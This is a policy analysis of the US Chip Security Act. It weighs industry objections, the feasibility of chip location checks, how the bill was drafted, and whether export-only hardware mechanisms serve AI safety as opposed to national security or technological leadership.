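A mechanism that monitors every computation could reduce performance much more. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so each 1% of lost performance would be like losing about 17,000 of them, worth over $400 million at Burga's price. Most of that loss would fall on clusters in the United States. The cost objection is therefore much stronger for domestic workload checks than for location checks on exports. It would also come from different people, because cloud companies and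 developers would bear the cost. Chip designers would lose little if every American customer's chips ran 1% slower, and might even sell more of them.

### Feasibility

Neuffer's description of the bill's mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" is the opponents' best-known phrase, and it covers several different complaints. The association had raised similar doubts in July 2025, when it and other trade groups, including TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

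One objection is that the original bill allowed only 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. According to Transformer, James Petrie, a compute security researcher, replied that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. If so, nobody has to redesign the chip, and IAPS thinks the software could be ready in as little as six months.

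Another objection is that owners could cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that they can easily fake a location that the chip reports for itself, and that delay-based methods are often too unreliable to pinpoint a chip. GeoComply, one of the tracking companies, answers in *The Chip Security Act* (2026) that it is physically impossible to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. That is true of the signal, but the paper assumes that nobody can extract the chip's key. The argument is sound against ordinary smugglers but too confident about a skilled state, which might be able to extract the key.

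The Center's best point is that a chip's location doesn't show who owns or uses it, which officials would also need to know. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google, Microsoft, or a shell company training models for a Chinese customer. The problem would be worse for a domestic safety regulator, which would already know where the chips were, so location checks would add little. Both at home and abroad, checks would also be difficult in data centres that stay off the internet for security, because no outside server can reach their chips.

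The "untested" objection has become harder to defend since March. The use of Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 GPUs shows that the software works at a fair scale for customers who chose to install it. That use doesn't show how well the software would work against owners trying to spoof it, so the trade groups can still reasonably ask for that test.

### Nvidia in private and in public

On 12 November 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that cast doubt on the claim of infeasibility. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

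Foster is the only witness and wants the bill to pass, so his account calls for some caution. It is plausible because Nvidia had built software with a location function by December 2025, but it is unclear what the representatives agreed they could do. Answering a landmark server is much easier than resisting a government that has physical control of the chip, and submitting an annual inventory is easier still. The trade association's statement was about on-chip mechanisms. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting the tools voluntarily.

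Nvidia had publicly argued that there was little to fix. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When the magazine asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing capacity. That is very hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total.

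Huang gave up this argument on 1 December, when House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours about Nvidia's business dealings, including its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling GPUs to China. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang admitted some chips had reached China but said Nvidia hadn't known. Members of both parties now want to see what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia. Megaspeed says that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it, and has hired lawyers to investigate.

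Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he said that his earlier statements were not lies and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that, according to Huang, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because its inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

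The designers had cited doubt about whether smuggling was happening as a reason for delay. The testimony settles that question, but not whether a mandate would be secure or affordable. The Megaspeed inspections help illustrate the case for remote checks. An inspector cannot tell what is in a box if the owner steers them away from it, but a system that checked for a response from every registered chip would at least show which chips had not responded.

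Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg saw NVIDIA's November overhaul as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. The company said it trusted Congress to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and how many, and it backed a law to give Commerce's remote-access rules a firmer legal basis. It also promised to work with Congress against smuggling, but that falls short of endorsing the Chip Security Act.

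Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use the software also does not meet the test Reber set in August 2025, because the software is no longer optional for them. Nvidia has therefore drawn the same line between foreign and domestic customers as Congress, though no law requires it to.

### The silence of the cloud companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not appear to have said publicly whether they support location checks on exported chips or would accept them at home. TechNet's membership extends well beyond chipmakers, so its signature on the July 2025 letter may reflect the views of some cloud companies, but it doesn't commit any of them to that position.

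A large American cloud company could probably meet the bill's requirements abroad with inventories it keeps anyway, while smaller foreign competitors would also have to deal with Nvidia's software requirement and the new licence rule. A customer in Kuala Lumpur choosing between Microsoft and a local neocloud might find that Microsoft could get chips sooner. Export-only rules therefore cost the American cloud companies little and may win them business. The November rule on remote access may also win them business, because it makes it harder for data centres in Malaysia to take Chinese customers but leaves those in the United States free to do so.

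Domestic checks would reverse these incentives. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so they would do most of the work of installing the checks and answering the regulator's questions. Because 78% of new capacity was going into the United States in early 2026, extending a rule from exported chips to all new ones would more than quadruple the number it covered. The cloud companies would also have to explain to customers such as banks and hospitals why a government was monitoring the chips those customers rented. They would probably object publicly, though none has said what it would do.

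### What Anthropic supports and what it gains

Anthropic is the frontier developer with the clearest record on chip exports. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sent to the Commerce Department in April 2025, it urged the government to keep and strengthen the Biden administration's export framework. It wanted the government to give BIS more money for enforcement and to lower the limit, then 1,700 H100s, on orders that companies in partly restricted countries could place without a licence.

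It also proposed requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

In this document, Anthropic asked for licences, agreements between governments and better enforcement. None of these recommendations involves a feature on the chip, although people sometimes expect Anthropic to favour chip-based governance because it supports export controls. It did not propose location checks for exported chips or for its own.

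The comment acknowledges one way that limits on foreign buyers help American developers. It says there are too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build the necessary data centres in the United States and overseas at the same time, and that a chip shortage already limits what American labs can do. Caps on foreign computing would keep more of the construction in America. A foreign data centre with 50,000 H100s would have about 4% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If a rule blocked the sale of those chips, Anthropic or a competitor might be able to rent them instead.

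Anthropic would also face weaker Chinese competitors, while chip designers would lose sales and foreign data centres would have to do the paperwork. The comment notes that some governments offer very large investments and energy supplies to American companies that build on their territory, and under strict caps developers would also have to give up some of that. But a developer short of chips at home has less use for a subsidised site abroad.

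Anthropic's chief executive has proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development. These would slow Anthropic in a way that export rules could not, but they don't settle whether the company would accept meters or locks on the chips it rents.

OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have taken a position on the Chip Security Act. They have little reason to, because the bill does not affect their clusters in the United States and requires little of them abroad. Their silence therefore does not show how they would react to a rule that covered domestic clusters, such as those in Abilene and Memphis.

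### The companies that would do the tracking

GeoComply is one of the six companies behind the letter supporting the bill. Perlo reports that GeoComply already helps Amazon Prime Video, the betting company FanDuel and the BBC restrict their services to approved areas. In a February 2026 paper published with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, the company asks Congress to make location verification a core part of export controls.

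The paper cites financial sanctions as a precedent. The Treasury Department expects companies that provide online financial services to know where their users are, and American authorities have fined companies billions of dollars for serving people in sanctioned places. This is a fair example of location checks supporting national security. It also shows a legal duty creating demand for what GeoComply sells, which is a reason to discount the letter's forecast of higher chip sales.

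The landmark network alone would be a small business, at $12.5 million a year. Exporters might pay much more for software, investigations of suspicious results and proof of compliance. The tracking firms also have a commercial reason to want a mandate covering chips used in the United States, since it would enlarge their market. Yet GeoComply's paper discusses only exported chips, and nothing on the record explains why. The firms may not have thought about domestic checks, or they may not have wanted to add an unpopular provision to a popular bill.

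### Whether the opposition shaped the bill

The bill's most important limit, that it applies only to exports and transfers abroad, was already in the first version in May 2025. Nvidia and the trade associations had not yet published their objections, so public opposition did not produce the limit. Foster's plan, as he described it to Reuters earlier that month, was also about whether chips were where their export licences allowed. The sponsors were trying to catch smugglers. They may have left out domestic chips partly because they expected resistance, but nobody involved appears to have said so.

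Later drafts added limits that match the industry's complaints. The order of events helps show which of those limits a public objection could have caused.

| Limit in the bill | Objection it matches | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A year to comply instead of 180 days | Redesigning a chip takes years | In the draft of 15 July 2025, six days before the trade groups' letter |
| No duty to require kill switches | Remote shutdown would help hackers | In the same draft, about three weeks before Nvidia's post |
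| Audits and company certifications count as mechanisms | On-chip checks are untested | In the same draft, more than seven months before the association's statement |
| Workload verification removed from the methods to study | Exposing computations creates a back door | In the same draft; which came first is unclear |
| No duty to require physical changes for location checks | Cost and delay | The 2025 drafts had a broader exclusion, which the June 2026 text narrowed |
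| Stronger mechanisms become optional | The association's opposition to "blanket mandates" | Between August 2025 and June 2026, so possibly after the statement |
| Express exemption for chips in the United States | American users would inherit any security flaw | In the same period; no group is known to have asked for it publicly |

The July 2025 draft therefore contained several concessions before the best-known objections appeared. Companies may have raised them privately earlier, since trade groups often talk to congressional staff before they write open letters. The change to the rule on physical modifications went against the industry, because it left room for checks that use security hardware already in the chip.

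There is some evidence that lawmakers heard the industry's views. According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives discussed technical safeguards with a cosponsor, and the June 2026 text lists responding to industry feedback among the purposes of a later study. Neither shows that a company obtained a particular clause. Showing that would take evidence such as a marked-up draft or an account from the staff who wrote the clause, and none is public. The drafters could have lengthened the deadline simply because 180 days was too short.

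A more serious allegation is that a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed stopped after Nvidia became involved. Bot Mutiny says *MIT Technology Review* cited a *New York Times* report of this. If the report is right, it is evidence that Nvidia influenced the inquiry, but not evidence of who wrote the bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill despite the opposition, about three weeks after the association's statement. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) attributes the new urgency to the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder the week before.

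The Senate hearing on 3 December suggests a simpler explanation for why Congress has kept to exports. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, told the committee that members of both parties were "of one mind" on national security. Warren, its senior Democrat, said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in unlimited AI development, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. But she treated chips for China as a separate question, and said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to have the technology. Senators who disagree about regulating AI at home can all vote for checks on exports. A bill that also covered chips used in the United States would lose some of those votes and give the cloud companies and frontier developers their first strong reason to oppose it.

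## Whether the proposals' claims to serve safety hold up

Supporters of the Chip Security Act include defence hawks and people who fear that AI could escape human control. They can all say that the bill would make Americans safer, but they do not all mean the same thing. "Safety" can refer to at least three aims, and a rule can serve one without serving the others.

### Three aims

Researchers usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from AI systems, whoever builds them. By that definition, an AI agent that breaks into a government's computers is as much a safety problem if it is American as if it is Chinese.

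Protecting national security means guarding against a country's adversaries, and the danger need not come from AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an American company that paid $140 million because the Chinese military had used its chip software to simulate hypersonic missiles.

A technological lead is a position relative to competitors, so American companies can have the best models and sell the most chips even if those models are dangerous.

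If the United States and China both slowed their largest training runs by the same amount, the risk from uncontrolled AI would probably fall, but the American lead would stay roughly the same. If Nvidia sold another million chips to honest buyers in the Gulf, the United States would gain market share and its security might not suffer. But more organisations could train powerful models, and a location check would not show how they trained them.

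One measure can sometimes serve AI safety, American security and the American lead at once. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If a model like that had dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, stopping the smuggling would serve all three aims. But the safety benefit would depend on what the model could do, which the check does not measure.

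### What the bill and its supporters say it is for

The original bill in the U.S. House of Representatives began with five statements of opinion under the heading "sense of Congress". Two are mainly about leadership and influence: American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI, and supplying allies with computing power earns goodwill. A third is about the need to protect exported chips for both competitiveness and national security. A fourth, that chip security mechanisms will improve compliance with export law and help keep chips from "bad actors", has a security aim. The last, that better detection of smuggling will allow "larger shipments" to more countries, is mostly about selling chips.

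The August 2025 U.S. House draft added a sixth statement, that smuggling to China is a significant and growing problem. None of the six mentions harm from an AI system itself.

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives has no such statements, so its purpose has to be inferred from its provisions. It directs Commerce to recommend mechanisms that preserve American technology leadership and to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It also requires an annual report on the use of AI by the Chinese military's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. It requires nothing similar about American developers, and the word "safety" does not appear in it.

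The sponsors have been just as clear in combining leadership with security. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) quotes Cotton on "safeguarding America's technological edge" and selling more technology abroad without endangering national security. In a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, released by Cotton's office, Cotton and Huizenga wrote that the world's computing infrastructure "must be built on American technology".

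*Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) includes statements from the four main House sponsors. Huizenga talks about maintaining a technological advantage. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wants to keep advanced technology out of "the wrong hands". John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, objects to China using American chips for its military and for surveillance. Surveillance of Chinese citizens is a harm AI can cause that doesn't directly threaten American security. But Moolenaar objects only to one government's use of AI, and his concern doesn't extend to AI systems regardless of who builds them.

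Foster came closest to an AI safety argument. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the Chinese Communist Party or its military might turn out to be using large arrays of chips to design weapons, or to work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He called this "as immediate as nuclear technology". This fear is partly about the technology itself, but in that interview Foster expressed it as a fear of China having the technology.

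Outside Congress, most supporters make the same case. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called the bill essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology without helping adversaries. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* (Kit Conklin) argues for "trusted trade" and for expanding Western dominance in AI. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) puts its aim in its title. In Congress, Senator Warren wants to protect "American economic and national security", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*.

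It is therefore unfair to fault Cotton or Warren for backing a bill that does nothing about OpenAI's clusters in Texas. They said the bill would help keep chips from China, and it should be judged on whether it would. The domestic exemption still matters by that standard as a gap in enforcement, because a smuggler can buy a server in Florida.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's briefing covers the Chinese military, human rights abuses, smuggling to Russia and Iran, and the AI race, although the group's name suggests a focus on AI safety. One benefit it lists is that chips kept from adversaries go to American firms, which is not obviously a benefit to anyone worried about frontier models in general. In a second briefing, the group says the Act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". The group does not claim in either briefing that the bill would make AI systems safer.

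The researchers who design these mechanisms do claim that they serve safety. O'Gara and colleagues write that hardware-enabled mechanisms "should target frontier AI development", because the most capable systems raise the limit on what an attacker could do. They worry about misuse, military use and loss of control, and they do not confine any of these risks to China. An export-only rule would fall well short of their goals, which is a fair criticism of anyone who presents such a rule as a way to meet them.

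### Four questions for an AI safety claim

A proposal that claims to prevent harm from AI systems should have good answers to four questions:

1. **Does coverage follow the risk?** The rule should apply to the chips on which developers train and run the most dangerous models, wherever those chips are.
2. **Does the mechanism observe anything relevant to harm?** Useful evidence might include the size of a training run or which safety tests a developer carried out.
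3. **Who can trigger or change it?** If one official can relax the rule to help exports, it may disappear when it is most needed.
4. **Does the rule-maker accept it too?** A government that exempts its own companies needs another way to deal with the risk they create, and other countries will be slower to trust its motives.

A rule that does badly on either of the first two questions can't do much directly about harm. The other two are about whether the rule would survive political pressure and whether anyone else would cooperate. The test doesn't favour hardware. Illinois's audits of frontier developers, for instance, involve no chip mechanisms and would do fairly well on it.

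The June 2026 amendment's claim to serve safety holds up poorly. A Norwegian university that imported one server with eight AI chips would need some form of mechanism, but OpenAI's site in Abilene would not. O'Gara and colleagues instead recommend focusing on the few largest developers and leaving academics and startups alone. Under rough assumptions, an export-only rule would reach about 5% of the leading developers' research and training capacity.

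The mechanism only has to show whether a chip has been diverted, so it does not need to collect any information about the model. The Commerce Secretary has control and can waive the rules, with competitiveness as one of the grounds. The purposes for which Commerce should consider stronger mechanisms do not include responding to a dangerous model.

A FlexHEG could serve safety much better or just as badly, depending on where governments installed it. The device can measure the size of a training run and prove that a developer carried out particular tests, but neither is enough to show that a model is safe. Under a reciprocal agreement, it would cover American and Chinese clusters, and the participating states would jointly control changes to its rules. If only exported chips carried the device, it would miss most frontier training and would not bind American developers at home.

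**Domestic chip licensing** would cover the right clusters if it applied to the largest ones in the United States. A government could refuse to renew a licence until the developer disclosed what its chips were computing, which the licence itself would not reveal. O'Gara and colleagues would consider licensing where the risks from AI development justify it, or "when dealing with less trusted actors". A licence based on risk would have to cover Abilene, while one based on distrust might cover only Malaysia. As described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster's planned 2027 bill leaves open which reason would apply.

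| Question | June 2026 amendment | FlexHEG under a reciprocal agreement | Domestic chip licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does coverage follow the risk? | No, it exempts chips in the United States | Mostly, but older chips would need other checks | Yes, if it covers the largest clusters |
| Does it observe anything relevant to harm? | No, only diversion | Partly: the size of training runs, and which tests took place | Not directly, but renewal could depend on reports |
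| Who can trigger or change it? | The Commerce Secretary | The participating states together | Whoever controls the signing key, which could be one government or several |
| Does the rule-maker accept it too? | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison makes the FlexHEG and domestic licensing look better than they should because it leaves out how close each proposal is to being adopted. Congress may pass some version of the Chip Security Act within weeks, but nobody has built a FlexHEG that two rival governments trust, and Foster has not introduced the licensing bill.

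### The stepping-stone defence

A supporter who cares about AI safety could accept all these criticisms of the amendment and still want it to pass as a first step. Rehman, who supports an international pause on AI development, argues more narrowly that Commerce should keep mandatory records of exported chips because they could be "super useful for treaty verification later". O'Gara and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that new hardware takes years to reach the market, so researchers should create tools now and let governments decide later whether to use them.

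In full, the defence has three premises:

1. Export rules will pay for the development of chip mechanisms and put them in place.
2. The same technology can later check workloads.
3. Politics will then allow governments to use it at home.

#### Would export rules pay for the technology?

The original bill fitted this premise fairly well, because Commerce would have had to require any stronger mechanisms it judged suitable. Senator Tom Cotton's office said the longer deadline for these mechanisms allowed for the years needed to develop the next generation of chips. Chip designers would have had a reason to spend money on new security hardware.

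The June 2026 text gives them much less reason, because it requires no physical change to a chip for location checks, makes the stronger mechanisms optional, and accepts audits and attestations.

Even if Commerce required delay-based checks, the requirement would lead to little investment. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the cost of designing a leading-edge AI chip at more than $500 million, so firmware costing under $1 million would add less than 0.2% to the design budget. This low cost is a good argument for the check as an export rule, but it also means the requirement would not fund the development of anything like a FlexHEG.

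The later assessments that the amendment requires are better evidence for the premise. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress four of them, one each December from 2028 to 2031. Each would have to examine ways of preventing tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. A regulator who wanted to check workloads would need this information.

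Commerce would also have to develop incentives for "industry-wide" adoption and recommend looser export rules for chips with the mechanisms. Designers might respond by putting the mechanisms in every chip, including those sold in the United States. Conklin notes that one export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia, and that BIS would need dedicated staff to follow up on suspicious location data. Those staff would also leave the bureau better prepared to supervise American clusters if Congress asked it to.

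But the bill sets aside no money for any of this work. A weaker version of the premise is true. The bill would probably produce knowledge, some software and perhaps a more capable regulator, but it gives companies little reason to develop new hardware.

#### Could the same technology check workloads?

Some of the infrastructure for checking a chip's location could also be used to check its workload. Both checks need a key that identifies the chip, a way to send signed messages to a verifier, and a record of which chips exist. A workload check also needs a trustworthy meter and a way to tell which chips worked on the same model, neither of which is needed to check location.

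The amendment's research agenda does little to fill that gap. It gives four examples of work for Commerce to support:

- updating threat models;
- tracing materials and data through a product's life;
- improving databases of assurance practices;
- finding ways to share information about chips while protecting trade secrets.

Better threat models would help with any mechanism, and better tracing could help with a census of chips, but none of the examples involves measuring computation. In 2025 the drafters dropped the requirement to study workload verification. The House Select Committee on China's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act* describes the bill's study of further safeguards as a search for ways to stop theft, misuse and diversion.

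This premise also conflicts with how supporters have defended the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location software "could not access computational content or monitor workloads". It also says the Act forbids kill switches, though the relevant clause only avoids requiring them. Location checks that have nothing to do with workload monitoring would not be much of a step towards it. But if they are a step towards it, Nvidia and Dean Ball have more reason to be suspicious than the Fund's reassurance suggests.

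Supporters can answer this by saying that today's software cannot monitor workloads but that later software, using the same keys, could. That is accurate, but the bill would lose votes if they said so, because many of its backers want to catch smugglers and have never agreed to inspections of American companies.

#### Would politics allow its use at home?

So far the bill's history is evidence against the idea that its drafters were quietly preparing to extend the checks to domestic chips. They added an express exemption for those chips even though the main mandate already left them out, when anyone planning an extension would have had good reason to leave the question open. Nothing they have published supports the other explanation, that they added the exemption to calm opponents and expected to return to the subject later.

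Politics may be changing for other reasons. Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage describes opposition to AI and data centres that technology executives had failed to anticipate and that is growing before the November 2026 midterm elections. Foster's licensing bill would also test how far Congress is willing to go.

If voters push Congress to regulate frontier developers, it can use audits, reporting duties and inspectors, whether or not exporters have spent two years checking where their chips are. Export checks would make the difference only if Congress wanted to monitor domestic chips and was waiting for the technology. There is no sign of that at present.

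#### How much the defence is worth

The argument works only if all three premises are true. If the first has a 70% chance of being true, and each later one has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about one in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The evidence for the third premise suggests a lower figure.

A one-in-three chance could still be worth having, because location checks are cheap and are separately justified as a way to catch smugglers. Any benefit to AI safety would be an extra benefit of an export-control law. But anyone whose main goal was to verify training in Texas would do better to fund research on meters and tamper resistance directly, which is closer to what O'Gara and colleagues recommend.

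Timing is also a problem. Commerce might not require stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030, even on exported chips, and a domestic version would come later still. Rehman objects that some of the bill's deadlines fall after the point when Rehman expects advanced AI to arrive.

The defence that the sponsors see the bill as a first step would be much more convincing with a few changes to the text. Congress could put workload verification back into the study, pay for the research, and make the records of exported chips compulsory. It could also ask Commerce to report on how the mechanisms might work in American data centres, without requiring anyone to install them. The exemption could stay in place during this work.

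### When other laws can justify partial coverage

Supporters can also argue that a rule can be a sensible part of a larger system without covering everyone. A country may inspect imported food at the port and domestic food at the factory, and the port inspections can still be meant to keep food safe even though domestic food does not go through them. Similarly, the US government could use chips to check on data centres abroad, where its inspectors have little power, and use ordinary law, such as the state laws on frontier developers, to supervise companies at home.

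This reply is right in principle. The fourth question in the test is whether the rule-maker accepts the same check, but an equivalent duty under another law could be just as good. The reply would be sound if four conditions were met.

The reply fails as a defence of the June amendment because the two sets of rules address different dangers. A state safety law covers how a developer manages catastrophic risks, while a location check tests whether a chip has gone to China and would not identify dangerous models. The reply would suit an export rule that required reports on large training runs in Malaysia or Norway while American auditors examined similar runs in Texas.

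Domestic law already addresses smuggling by banning the export of chips without a licence, but it does not require anyone to account for a server before it leaves the country.

**The domestic law has to cover the companies and models that create the risk.** It should apply to developers that train on their own chips as well as those that rent them, and to models used only inside the company. A law that covered only products on sale would leave a gap, and the chip exemption would make it worse.

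Regulators at home need evidence as reliable as the evidence they demand abroad. Otherwise a Malaysian company has to prove what an American company only has to assert. The domestic evidence could come from a different source, such as auditors with access to internal records. American regulators still depend heavily on what developers report.

**The domestic law has to last.** Congress could override the state laws but keep the export rule and its exemption, which would remove the justification for treating American clusters differently. Drafters could guard against this by limiting the exemption to developers subject to an adequate safety law. The current exemption applies to every covered chip in the United States, whatever other laws its owner has to follow.

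If good domestic regulation is a reason to exempt a developer in Texas from chip checks, it is also a reason to exempt one in France whose government holds it to the same standard. But the June amendment does not include the quality of a country's AI laws among the grounds on which Commerce may vary the mechanisms.
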